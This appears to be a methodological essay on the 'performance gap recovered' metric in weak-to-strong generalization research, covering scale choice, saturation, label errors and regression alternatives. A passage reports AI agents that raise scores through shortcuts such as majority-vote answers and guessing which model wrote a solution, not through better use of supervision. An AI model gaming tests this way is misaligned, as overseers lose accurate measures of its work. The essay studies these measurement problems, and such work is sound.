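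In one study of mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its alignment, researchers trained models on 24 data mixtures. The mixtures had different shares of five kinds of logic problem: ciphers, invented arithmetic operations, formal logic, counterfactual reasoning and puzzles. The researchers then fine-tuned each model with extra data for the domains that had received little. Accuracy rose by 4.32 points on average. Five domains form ten pairs, so the 24 models have 240 pairs whose gaps could close.

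Under the difference rule, a gap counted as closed if it shrank by at least 5 points, and none of the 240 gaps did. Under the ratio rule, the gap was 1 minus the ratio of the weaker domain's accuracy to the stronger domain's, and it counted as closed if it shrank by at least 10% of its original size. 30 of the 240 gaps met this threshold.

A result can meet the ratio rule without the weaker domain catching up. If accuracies of 20% and 40% rise to 25% and 45%, the difference is still 20 points, but the ratio gap falls from 0.50 to 0.44, a reduction of 11%. The rule can also mislead when two domains swap places, because Xu and Zheng order each pair by accuracy after fine-tuning, which makes the original gap negative. Taken literally, their formula then gives a closure of more than 100%, even if the new gap is wider than the old one.

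A count of zero might mean that the gains were too small to close any gaps. To check this, Xu and Zheng kept each model's five gains but randomly shuffled which domain received which gain. Over 2,000 shuffles, an average of 13.8 gaps closed under the difference rule and 77.9 under the ratio rule. The real counts were well below these averages, at 0 and 30 respectively, so the size of the gains cannot explain them. Under both rules, the gains went to the wrong domains for closing gaps.

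One possible reason is that the domains that were already ahead tended to gain the most. The average gains were 6.4 points for counterfactual reasoning, 5.7 for operations, 4.6 for logic, 3.4 for ciphers and 1.5 for puzzles. The model trained on equal shares of all five had its accuracies in the same order, from 81.2% on counterfactual reasoning down to 12.5% on puzzles. Some of the gaps may therefore reflect how hard the domains are to learn, which extra data for neglected domains would not change much.

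Some of the gaps could be closed, despite the zero. In a further test on six of the mixtures, Xu and Zheng gave all the fine-tuning data to the domain with the smallest share in mid-training. This closed 12 of 60 gaps by the difference rule, but the average gain fell from 4.34 points to 2.26.

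## Scores near saturation and the choice of scale

A gap can be small because two models have similar abilities, or because the test is saturated, meaning it is too easy to tell them apart. Accuracy stops at 100%, so once the ceiling model can answer the hardest questions, further ability doesn't raise its score. The student can still catch up by learning to answer the easier questions, so it looks closer to the ceiling than it is. Adding more questions of the same kind reduces the noise in the scores but doesn't correct this bias.

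### The same models on easier and harder tests

Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, can show how large this effect is. In its simplest version, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, use this formula to estimate how hard the questions in 25 benchmarks are. Suppose the supervisor has an ability of 0, the student 2 and the ceiling model 4, so the student has made up half of the difference in ability. Here is how the three would score on four invented tests, each with questions of a single difficulty:

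| Difficulty (b) | Floor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 99.8 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 98.2 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 88.1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 11.9 | 50.0 | 0.21 |

The models are the same in every row, yet the recovered share ranges from a fifth to nearly nine tenths. Very hard tests bias this share in the opposite direction from easy ones, because the supervisor and the student both score close to zero.

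### EleutherAI's saturated datasets

EleutherAI found saturated scores when it repeated the weak-to-strong experiments on 25 language datasets, with a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model supervising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. It measured performance as the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC), where guessing scores 0.5 and ranking every positive example above every negative one scores 1. On four datasets (OpenBookQA and three from the ETHICS collection), the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model all scored above 0.999. EleutherAI excluded these four from its other results, and PGR was positive on all of the remaining 21.

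With all three scores above 0.999, the gap is less than 0.001. In a test with 500 positive and 500 negative examples, ranking one positive example below half of the negatives gets 250 of the 250,000 pairs wrong. This lowers the score by 0.001, which is more than the whole gap. A more basic reason to drop such datasets is that a supervisor with nearly perfect rankings is not weak on that task, so its labels can't be used to test whether a student can overcome bad supervision.

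EleutherAI also trained probes on the strong model's activations, using the weak labels. The probes did badly on many datasets but occasionally beat the fine-tuned student. The first plot of their PGRs cuts off some extremely low values, as EleutherAI notes, so the probes look better than they were. Without the raw scores, a reader cannot tell whether a missing point represents a terrible probe or a moderately bad one on a dataset with a tiny gap.

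### Accuracy, log-odds and log error

Researchers could try to undo the compression by stretching the top of the scale, but this changes the PGR. Only affine changes of scale leave it alone. To see why, let g be another scale and suppose PGR comes out the same on it for every student between a given floor and ceiling:

(g(S) − g(W)) / (g(C) − g(W)) = (S − W) / (C − W)

Solving for g(S) gives

g(S) = g(W) + (S − W) × (g(C) − g(W)) / (C − W)

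W and C are fixed, so the right-hand side is a constant plus a multiple of S, which makes g affine between the floor and the ceiling.

Two natural scales for an accuracy a are not affine. One is the log-odds, ln(a/(1 − a)). The other is log error, −ln(1 − a), which rises by the same amount each time the error rate halves. They give these scores:

| Floor, student, ceiling (%) | PGR in accuracy | PGR in log-odds | PGR in log error |
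|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 95, 99 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 60, 70, 80 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

In the first row, the student halves the supervisor's error rate from 10% to 5%, while the ceiling model cuts it tenfold to 1%. The student therefore recovers ln 2/ln 10 = 0.30 of the gap in log error. The first-row student has a higher PGR than the second-row student if PGR uses accuracy, but a lower one on either of the other scales.

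This reversal also occurs in real results. On SciQ, Lang and colleagues' student models had PGRs of 0.46 with GPT-2 as supervisor and 0.45 with the better supervisor, Qwen-1.8B. Recalculated in log-odds, the scores are 0.32 and 0.36, so the student with the better supervisor scores higher. In log error, the difference is wider, at 0.28 and 0.34.

Measuring PGR in log error rather than accuracy always lowers the score of a student between the floor and the ceiling, because each further point of accuracy counts for more than the last. Log-odds also lowers it if the floor is at least 50%. A student below the floor or above the ceiling gets a higher score on these scales. With a floor of 90% and a ceiling of 99%, a student at 85% has a PGR of −0.56 in accuracy but −0.18 in log error, so the log scale makes a harmful method look less harmful.

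### Which scale suits which question

Accuracy is the right scale if every mistake is about equally harmful. Over 1,000 answers, the three models in the 90-95-99 example make about 100, 50 and 10 mistakes. The student avoids 50 of the 90 mistakes that the ceiling model avoids, so a PGR of 0.56 describes the reduction correctly.

Log-odds is better for comparing ability across tests of different difficulty. In the item response formula, the log-odds of a correct answer is θ − b, so b cancels out of the PGR. On all four invented tests above, the score in log-odds is exactly 0.5. But this only works when the questions within a test are about equally hard. If half of the questions have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 4, the same three models get a PGR of 0.34 in accuracy and 0.31 in log-odds. To recover the 0.5, researchers would have to estimate the abilities from the answers to individual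 questions.

Log error fits questions about reliability, such as how many times rarer mistakes have become. But someone who needs a model to complete long runs without a mistake might prefer to use the average number of answers per mistake. This is 10, 20 and 100 for the three models, which gives a PGR of 10/90 = 0.11. The same results therefore give scores from 0.11 to 0.56 depending on the scale, all correctly calculated.

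Both log scales become infinite at a perfect score. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering all of 100 test questions correctly. If the ceiling model does so, every student's PGR is 0. Adding half a mistake to each model's error count avoids the infinity, but the result then depends heavily on this correction. The log scales are also noisy just below 100%, where a few mistakes more or less change the score a lot.

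For some questions, researchers can avoid choosing a scale. EleutherAI found that the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy training on 16 of its 21 datasets. A t-test on the average difference gave p = 0.135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = 0.079. Both results can change with the scale, because the scale affects the relative sizes of the differences. A sign test uses only the 16 wins and five losses and gives p = 0.013. This appears to be stronger evidence, but the test treats the datasets as independent, and choosing a test after seeing the results makes its result somewhat less trustworthy.

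### When errors approach zero

Theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalization shows how much the scales can differ. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies a teacher and a student that are both random feature models, which are two-layer networks with a fixed random first layer and trained output weights. The narrow teacher learns from correct targets, while the much wider student learns only from the teacher's predictions. Performance is squared error, scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1.

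The student can beat the teacher because its training stops early. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) splits the student's error into a part from what the student has yet to learn, which shrinks during training, and a part from the teacher's random errors, which grows as the student copies them. With unlimited training, the student ends up with exactly the teacher's error, so its PGR is 0.

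How much better the student can get depends on the teacher. Write L_W for the teacher's error and L_S for the student's. Medvedev and colleagues prove that

L_S ≥ (3/4) × L_W²

so a teacher with an error of 0.01 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.000075. Oliveira and Paquette derive the same kind of limit without the factor of 3/4, using formulas that approximate the errors of large networks. They also find that a well-chosen stopping time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the target is a single spherical harmonic (a basic wave pattern on a sphere). For networks with the common ReLU activation, this result relies on an assumption that they support with simulations but do not prove. A target that mixes several such patterns can fall short of the limit, since each pattern may need a different stopping time.

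Suppose now that the student does as well as it can, with L_S = L_W². If the ceiling model makes no errors at all, then

PGR = (L_W − L_W²) / L_W = 1 − L_W

and the score approaches 1 as the teacher improves. In log error, the student recovers none of the gap, because the ceiling is infinitely far away. A fairer comparison gives the ceiling model a small error that also shrinks as the teacher improves, here L_W⁴ (an arbitrary choice):

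| Teacher's error | Student's error | Ceiling's error | PGR in squared error | PGR in log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00000001 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.000000000001 | 0.999 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the student's error is still a million times the ceiling's, although its ordinary PGR is almost perfect. More generally, if the student's error is L_W^p and the ceiling's is L_W^k, with k at least p, then for any p above 1 the ordinary PGR approaches 1 as the errors shrink, while the log-error score stays at (p − 1)/(k − 1). The lower bound on L_S keeps p from staying above 2 as the errors shrink, so for k = 4 the log-error score cannot settle above one third. Medvedev and colleagues remark that PGR is not a fine enough measure of the improvement.

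*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) reports that weak-to-strong training can change the scaling law of the test error, meaning the rate at which the error falls as resources grow. On a log scale, this change appears as a steeper line. Ordinary PGR would approach 1 whether the line became slightly or much steeper.

The bound also limits PGR for bad teachers. With an error-free ceiling, PGR can be at most 1 − (3/4) × L_W, which is about 0.33 for a teacher with an error of 0.9. Medvedev and colleagues write that a strong student cannot "boost" a teacher that is barely better than chance to a small error. In this setting, a low PGR may be the best any student could achieve.

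The bound covers students with pretrained features only if their predictions start at zero. A pretrained language model may give good answers before it sees any weak labels, so its final error could be smaller than the bound allows. The results are therefore a reason to be careful with PGRs near 1, but they don't establish a limit on what language models can learn from weak supervision.

### Wrong test labels

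Real tests also contain mistakes in their labels. Suppose a test has two possible answers and a random fraction e of its labels are wrong. A model with true accuracy a agrees with a correct label when it is right and with a wrong label when it is wrong, so its expected measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + (1 − 2e)a

This is an affine change, so the PGR calculated from expected accuracies stays the same. With 5% wrong labels, true accuracies of 90%, 95% and 99% become 86.0%, 90.5% and 94.1%, and the PGR is still 0.56. But the gap shrinks from 9 points to 8.1, and with 1,000 questions, the standard error of the measured ceiling rises from 0.31 to 0.75 points.

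Label errors do change the PGR on log scales. Using the measured accuracies raises the PGR in log-odds from 0.31 to 0.46 and the PGR in log error from 0.30 to 0.45. Log scales emphasise the difference between a 1% and a 5% error rate, and a few wrong labels hide most of that difference. If the label error rate e is known, researchers can recover the true accuracy as (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e) before taking logarithms.

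The ratio also changes if the ceiling is a fixed 100% instead of a measured score. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) scores training methods on safety benchmarks by a "closed fraction", which uses the untrained model as the floor and the benchmark's maximum as the ceiling. If 5% of the labels on a two-answer test are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%. With the 86% floor from the example, its closed fraction would be 9/14 = 0.64.

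Chen and colleagues' best method against reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) closed 96% of the gap, so the maximum on those benchmarks must be nearly attainable. Their best method against sycophancy closed 26%, but that figure alone does not show how much more a better method could have closed. Chen and colleagues combine benchmarks by a geometric mean, so a method that yields no improvement on just one benchmark gets an overall score of zero.

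Label errors do more damage when some of the models make the same mistakes as the labelers. In the next table, which uses invented numbers, 5% of the labels are wrong and one model at a time agrees with all of the wrong ones. On the correctly labeled questions, the three accuracies are again 90%, 95% and 99%.

| Model that agrees with all wrong labels | Measured floor, student, ceiling (%) | Measured PGR | True PGR |
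|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0, 90.5, 94.1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Supervisor | 90.5, 90.5, 94.1 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Student | 86.0, 95.3, 94.1 | 1.14 | 0.03 |
| Ceiling model | 86.0, 90.5, 99.1 | 0.34 | 1.23 |

If all three models agreed with every wrong label, the measured and true PGRs would both be 0.56 again, so the bias comes from differences in how often the models agree with the wrong labels. Such differences are likely in weak-to-strong experiments. The ceiling model trains on labels from the same source as the test labels and can learn their systematic mistakes directly, while the student is exposed to these mistakes only to the extent that the supervisor has learned them. The student may therefore answer correctly more often than its PGR suggests.

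### What an average can miss

Even with perfect labels, a single PGR for a whole test combines questions on which the student may have recovered very different shares of the gap. Suppose the floor, student and ceiling score 90%, 98% and 98% on easy questions, and 10%, 12% and 50% on hard ones. The student has recovered the whole gap on the easy questions and 5% of it on the hard ones. The overall PGR is 7.4/11.2 = 0.66 if 90% of the test is easy, but 5/24 = 0.21 if only half of it is.

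Sun and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between how difficult a benchmark's questions are and which difficulties matter to its user. They ran 12 models of widely different ability on most of 25 benchmarks, used published results for the rest, and placed each benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1. They then measured how far, on average, the questions would have to move to be evenly spread along the scale. The distance was at least 0.1 for 10 of the benchmarks. They use an even spread only as a default, for when there is no reason to care more about some difficulties than others.

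Benchmarks can also have holes, which are ranges of difficulty with no questions. The 30 problems of AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, leave one hole that covers almost 18% of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues prove that an improvement confined to a hole can be undetectable, however many times researchers repeat the test. The ceiling model could therefore be far better than the student throughout the hole and still get the same score, which would make the PGR 1. Small size is not the only cause of holes, since HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, has one almost as wide.

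Their remedy, BenchFill, uses a language model to rewrite existing questions until they fall near the middle of a hole, and people then check the new questions. They used it to expand AIME 2024 from 30 to 50 problems. Filling holes between existing questions helps locate differences within the test's range, but it does not show how much better the ceiling model is on questions harder than those in the test.

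### How quickly hard tests fill up

Harder tests can reduce saturation, but they may not stay hard for long. Wen and colleagues tried to build weak-to-strong tasks that were challenging and hard to game, and most of their baseline methods reached PGRs of only about 0.2. Yet their AI agents reached 0.97 on chat preferences within five days, in a study that the newsletter Import AI (2026) covered on 20 April. At that score, little of the original gap remains for comparing further methods.

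Agents can score high on such tests without making better use of weak supervision. On the mathematics task, the agents found that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. On the coding task, they grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them and worked out which groups contained more correct ones. Wen and colleagues therefore had the agents develop their methods on chat preferences and reserved mathematics and coding for testing whether the methods carried over.

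All three tasks require a yes-or-no judgement about an answer, so they are easy to score even when the underlying problem is hard. The chat task uses preferences from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, with RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 used to test performance on unfamiliar data. For mathematics, the unfamiliar problems come from AIME 2024 and 2025. For coding, the models train on easy to medium problems from the TACO collection, and its harder problems serve as the unfamiliar data.

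On the preference datasets that Le and colleagues use, the supervisor and ceiling model can both score far below 100% and still be too close for the gap between them to be useful. With Qwen models, both scored about 71% on Anthropic Helpful, and they differed by only about 0.08 points on PKU-SafeRLHF. One likely reason is that people often disagree about which of two answers is better, which would put the highest attainable accuracy well below 100%. But Le and colleagues' method reached 73.8% on Anthropic Helpful, so 71% was not the limit there.

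## When the ratio removes differences in capability, and when it does not

Even an exact PGR on an unsaturated test describes only one pair of models. To credit the score to the technique, researchers have to assume that the technique would recover the same fraction with other models.

### The constant-fraction assumption

Written as a formula, the assumption is

S = W + r(C − W)

where r belongs to the technique and does not depend on W or C. If this holds, every pair of models gives a PGR of r, and a result from two small models is comparable with a result from two large ones. If r varies from pair to pair, differences in PGR partly reflect the models.

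The assumption also requires a suitable scale, because a fraction that is constant in accuracy will generally vary in log-odds. Researchers have to obtain the floor and the ceiling in the same way for every pair, or differences in training effort will look like differences in r. The technique also must not raise the ceiling itself, as generative fine-tuning did.

The assumption is exactly true in one simple picture of training. Let u be the share of questions that only the ceiling model gets right, and v the share that only the supervisor gets right, so D = u − v. On these questions, the student gives the ceiling model's answer with probability r and the supervisor's answer otherwise. On questions that both models get right or both get wrong, the student does the same. The student then gains ru over its supervisor and loses rv, so S = W + r(u − v) = W + rD. Here r measures how often the student's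 own capability, rather than its labels, determines its answer. But r may differ between large and small students, and a student may override wrong labels more often than correct ones.

### Trends from a fixed technique

Other simple rules are just as plausible. A technique might add the same number of points to any supervisor's score, or leave every student the same number of points below its ceiling. In the next table, the supervisor always scores 60%, and all three rules give the same result when the ceiling is 70%:

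| Ceiling (%) | Constant fraction of 0.5: student (%), PGR | Constant gain of 5 points: student (%), PGR | Constant shortfall of 5 points: student (%), PGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 65, 0.50 | 65, 0.50 | 65, 0.50 |
| 80 | 70, 0.50 | 65, 0.25 | 75, 0.75 |
| 90 | 75, 0.50 | 65, 0.17 | 85, 0.83 |

As the strong model improves, the technique seems to get worse if its gain is constant and better if its shortfall is constant. Both trends reverse if the ceiling stays fixed and the supervisor improves. The technique follows one rule throughout each column, so neither trend is evidence that it works better or worse on larger models.

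### Results by model size

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models of widely varying sizes on weak labels and found that PGR varied by task. On the language tasks, PGR rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student. It was above 20% even for very weak supervisors with much larger students, and often above 50% for the largest students. On chess puzzles, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor but fell with the size of the student, and could exceed 40% when the two were close in size. On reward modeling, PGR stayed low even when the models were fairly close in size.

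The chess results resemble the constant-gain column because, with the smallest supervisors, student accuracy hardly changed with student size while the ceiling kept rising. The language results are closer to a constant shortfall, although compression near the top of the accuracy scale could contribute to that trend. Reward modeling comes closest to a constant fraction, but when r is only about 0.1, a small constant gain would look much the same.

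These trends are useful findings about the models and tasks. They mislead only if someone compares PGRs from different pairs and attributes the difference to the techniques.

The results for the confidence loss are harder to reconcile with a fixed r. If each technique recovered its own constant fraction of the gap, the one with the higher r would score higher on every pair. But on the language tasks, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for smaller students and much better when the student was much larger than the supervisor. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. Researchers who tested only small students could therefore have rejected the technique that works better for large ones.

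Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, in which a weak model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises a larger one still. If r is constant and between 0 and 1, this should help whenever the intermediate model's ceiling is above the floor. Suppose r is 0.5, the floor is 60%, and the ceilings of the intermediate and final models are 70% and 80%. Direct training takes the final model to 70%. With bootstrapping, the intermediate model reaches 65% and the final model reaches 65 + 0.5 × (80 − 65) = 72.5%. In general, one intermediate model with ceiling C₁ adds r(1 − r)(C₁ − W) points, where W is the floor.

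On chess, bootstrapping with two intermediate models improved PGR, especially for larger students. In preliminary experiments, it produced only small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling. The reward-modeling result is consistent with a constant r of 0.1, which predicts that one intermediate step adds only 9% of the gap. On the language tasks, an r of about 0.5 predicts a benefit of a quarter of the gap, which should have been easier to see. One possible explanation is that a student trained on weak labels makes different mistakes from an ordinary supervisor with the same accuracy, so the next student recovers a different fraction of the gap.

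### One supervisor, two image models

The image experiment tests the assumption with a single supervisor, AlexNet, and two DINO models as students. Burns and colleagues trained each student on AlexNet's labels for 40,000 images and tested it on another 10,000.

| DINO model | Floor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | Raw gain | Shortfall | PGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 57.8 |
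| ViT-B/8 | 56.6 | 64.2 | 74.9 | 7.6 | 10.7 | 41.5 |

The student based on ViT-B/8 has the lower PGR but is more accurate, so it is the better choice for someone who needs an image classifier. The ResNet-50 student's higher PGR means that AlexNet's labels brought out a larger share of that model's ability. The ViT-B/8 student would have reached 67.2%, three points more than it did, if the technique always recovered 57.8% of the gap, as it did with ResNet-50, and only 60.7% if the technique always added 4.1 points.

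Neither a change of scale nor noise obviously explains the difference. In log-odds, the PGRs are 0.57 and 0.38, so the order is the same. The difference of 16 points is about 1.9 standard errors if the errors in the accuracies are independent, and more if the models tend to get the same images right. However, Burns and colleagues trained the classifiers for 20 passes through the data on ResNet-50 and for five on ViT-B/8. Longer training can affect how closely a student copies its supervisor's mistakes, so the two results might not come from quite the same technique.

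### The kind of mistakes the supervisor makes

PGR can vary even when the floor and the ceiling stay the same, because two supervisors with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by training simple classifiers on one mid-sized model's internal representations of the SciQ science questions. The supervisors could use only the first features of each representation and the student could use all of them, so the student could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student copied many of the supervisors' errors and did not do much better than them.

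They then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct labels and randomly flipped enough of them to match the supervisors' accuracy. The student could not predict which labels were wrong, and its accuracy rose well above that of the labels. This is expected, because random errors partly average out over many examples.

Burns and colleagues also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student came close to the accuracy this supervisor had before they added the noise. Such noise can raise PGR even when the student does not improve. Suppose the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and a student that copies the supervisor also scores 80%, for a PGR of 0. Flipping 10% of the labels at random lowers their accuracy to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%. A student that filters out the noise still scores 80%, but its PGR rises to 6/16 = 0.38.

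On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues compared labels from a real weak model with several artificial sets of labels with the same error rate. They placed the errors on the longest prompts, on the shortest prompts, on the examples where the ceiling model was least sure, on those where it was most confidently right, or at random. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students learned errors on the longest prompts quickly, whereas with random errors they often kept improving throughout training. The best time to stop training therefore also depends on which examples the supervisor mislabels, and so does the PGR under any fixed stopping rule.

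The most extreme test made imitation trivial by adding a sentence with the weak supervisor's answer to every prompt. The supervisor's labels did not change, but average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 for plain fine-tuning and from around 0.8 to 0.046 for the confidence loss, although the confidence loss still recovered some of the gap on several tasks. The value of r therefore depends on the setting as well as the technique.

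Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied their weak supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did, which helps explain why PGR rose with student size on the language tasks. But they expect future models to be very good at predicting what people will say, because such models train on human data. Those models could therefore copy the mistakes of human supervisors, whom the weak models represent, more readily. A PGR measured with a small model as supervisor could then overestimate the PGR under a human supervisor with the same accuracy.

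### How much the two models' knowledge differs

The student may also override wrong labels more often than correct ones. Let a be the share of the u questions on which it rejects the supervisor's wrong answer, and b the share of the v questions on which it rejects a correct one. Then

PGR = (au − bv) / (u − v)

which reduces to r only if a and b are equal. Take a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, with a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%:

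| | Only ceiling model right (u) | Only supervisor right (v) | Student (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar knowledge | 0.25 | 0.05 | 71.5 | 0.58 |
| Different knowledge | 0.35 | 0.15 | 74.5 | 0.73 |

The floor, the ceiling and the student's habits are the same in both rows. The second student has a higher PGR because its knowledge differs more from its supervisor's.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses the same idea of complementary knowledge to explain how a student that starts at 60% accuracy can reach 75% by learning from a supervisor that scores 70%. The regression example from *Discrepancies are Virtue* is consistent with this explanation, since PGR fell as the two models' features overlapped more, even though the floor and ceiling stayed the same.

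Other theoretical work finds further causes in how the models train. In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) study ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients to reduce the effect of noise. They prove that a student can make up for a teacher whose penalty was too small, and show that it can also outperform the teacher because its own penalty suits the target better. In a nonlinear model, the student can learn easy features from the teacher while relying on its own broader pretraining for the hard ones.

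A toy calculation shows how the ridge penalty affects PGR. Suppose the true value of a quantity is 1 and a teacher's raw estimate has random error with variance 1. One teacher reports the raw estimate, so its expected squared error is 1. Another teacher halves the estimate first. Its average answer is 0.5, and its expected squared error is 0.5, with 0.25 from the bias and 0.25 from the noise.

The student halves whatever it is taught. If it learned from the true value, it would answer 0.5, so the ceiling's error is 0.25. When it learns from the first teacher, its error is 0.5 and its PGR is 0.5/0.75 = 0.67. The cautious teacher has already shrunk the estimate, and the student shrinks it again, so its error is 0.625 and its PGR is −0.125/0.25 = −0.5. The student uses the same technique in both cases, but the technique looks harmful when the teacher is better.

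The number of weak labels also affects PGR. In one setting of *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the teacher and student can represent exactly the same functions, but the student trains to convergence on too few teacher-labeled inputs to reproduce the teacher exactly. In a second setting, the student has more random features than the teacher, and the result depends on both the number of labeled inputs and the student's width. Two studies could therefore use the same models and technique but report different PGRs because one had more unlabeled data for the teacher to label.

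### Normalized gain in physics teaching

Physics education researchers have much longer experience with a ratio of this kind. They often give students the same multiple-choice test before and after a course and calculate the normalized gain:

g = (posttest − pretest) / (100 − pretest)

Normalized gain is PGR with the pretest as the floor, the posttest as the student's score and a fixed ceiling of 100%. A class that improves from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, as does one that improves from 80% to 90%. It is usually described as "the amount students learned divided by the amount they could have learned" (McKagan, Sayre and Madsen, 2016, *Normalized gain*).

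Richard Hake's *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods* (1998) popularized the measure with a survey of 62 introductory physics courses and 6,542 students. Normalized gain was below 0.3 in every lecture-based course and mostly between 0.3 and 0.7 in courses with active teaching. The correlation between normalized gain and pretest score was only +0.02, and Hake argued that the measure allowed a consistent comparison of classes with very different starting knowledge.

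Later studies did not always find this independence. *Interpreting FCI scores* (Coletta and Phillips, 2005) found a significant positive correlation between normalized gain and pre-course scores at three of four universities whose courses used active teaching. A follow-up, *Interpreting Force Concept Inventory Scores* (Coletta, Phillips and Steinert, 2007), compared individual students' gains with their scores on the SAT, an American college admission test, and found correlations of 0.57 for 335 high school students and 0.46 for 292 university students. Coletta and colleagues concluded that comparisons of classes have to account for differences in reasoning skills.

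*Comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (Nissen, Talbot and colleagues, 2018) used data on 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses. Normalized gain, which divides the improvement by the room for improvement, had a correlation of 0.43 with the average pretest score. Cohen's d, which divides the improvement by the standard deviation of the scores, had a correlation of −0.11 with the pretest, which was not statistically significant.

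The choice of measure affected conclusions about fairness. Nissen and colleagues compared men and women in 43 courses, and men had the higher pretest average in 41 of them. Men learned more in 33 of the courses by normalized gain, but in only about half by Cohen's d. They concluded that normalized gain is biased in favour of classes that start with higher scores. They argued that anyone who divides by the remaining room for improvement assumes that improvement gets harder as the starting score rises, although students with more prior knowledge usually go on to achieve more.

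Coletta and Steinert disagreed. They attributed the result to omitted variable bias, meaning that the analysis left out a variable related to both the pretest and the gain. They gave five examples in which careful analysis showed no bias from the starting score, including one that Nissen and colleagues had cited. They also argued that Cohen's d is less informative about teaching when reported as a single number.

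A correlation with the pretest cannot by itself show whether the ratio overcorrects for a high starting score or better-prepared students really learn a larger fraction of what remains. In both cases, a class's normalized gain depends on its students as well as its teaching. Dividing by the room for improvement did not reliably remove the students' influence, even with the ceiling fixed at 100%. PGR has the further problem that its ceiling changes with the strong model. It also has no natural version of Cohen's d, because an experiment with one student model has no class of scores from which to calculate a standard deviation.

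### Modelling the student's score

Nissen and colleagues recommend analysing individual posttest scores while controlling for the pretest and other relevant variables. According to *Examination of quantitative methods for analyzing data from concept inventories* (2020), physics education research has begun to use multiple regression and linear mixed-effects models, although researchers still debate the choice of method. The equivalent for weak-to-strong experiments would be a regression across many pairs of models:

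S = k + βW + γC + error

A constant fraction is the special case k = 0, β = 1 − r and γ = r. A constant gain has β = 1 and γ = 0, while a constant shortfall has β = 0 and γ = 1, so researchers could estimate the rule from the data instead of assuming it. Leaving out the error term, the corresponding PGR is

PGR = γ + [k + (β + γ − 1)W] / D

It is the same for every pair only if the expression in square brackets is zero or changes in proportion to D.

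Lang and colleagues' results with GPT-2 and Qwen-1.8B as supervisors allow a small test of β, because the student model and the ceiling stay the same. If r is constant, each extra point of supervisor accuracy should add 1 − r points to the student's accuracy. The last column estimates this slope from the GPT-2 result alone:

| Task | Rise in floor (points) | Rise in student (points) | Observed slope | Slope predicted by a constant fraction |
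|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 19.10 | 10.20 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| CosmosQA | 11.96 | 9.38 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| BoolQ | 14.01 | 14.96 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

On SciQ and CosmosQA, the assumption holds almost perfectly. On BoolQ, PGR more than quadrupled, but the student was only 1.5 points more accurate than a constant fraction would predict. That difference may be noise, so the experiment reasonably supports using PGR to adjust for the supervisor on a single task. It does not support comparisons across tasks, because with the same technique and models, r was about 0.46 on SciQ, 0.21 on CosmosQA and 0.04 on BoolQ.

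Yang and colleagues' results on GSM8K fit less well. If the student supervised by Llama2-7b had recovered 8.3% of the gap, as the student supervised by Gemma-2b did, it would have scored about 37%, but it scored 42.4%. The difference is more than twice its standard error if the errors are independent. The two supervisors came from different model families, so they may also have made different kinds of mistakes.

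To compare techniques, researchers would add a term for each one to the regression. The term's coefficient would estimate how many points the technique adds at a given floor and ceiling. If a technique helps mainly when the gap is large, as the confidence loss did, the regression also needs a term for the technique multiplied by the gap. Regression is worth the effort when studies used different pairs, or when someone wants to predict results for a new pair.

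The main obstacle is the amount of data. The standard error of γ is roughly

σ / (s_C × √(n(1 − ρ²)))

where σ is the scatter of student scores around the fitted line, s_C is the standard deviation of the ceilings, n is the number of pairs, and ρ is the correlation between floors and ceilings. With a scatter of 2 points and a standard deviation of 5 points, a standard error of 0.1 requires 16 pairs if floors and ceilings are unrelated. With a correlation of 0.9, it requires about 84. A high correlation is likely if researchers pool different tasks without adjusting for difficulty, because an easy task raises both scores.

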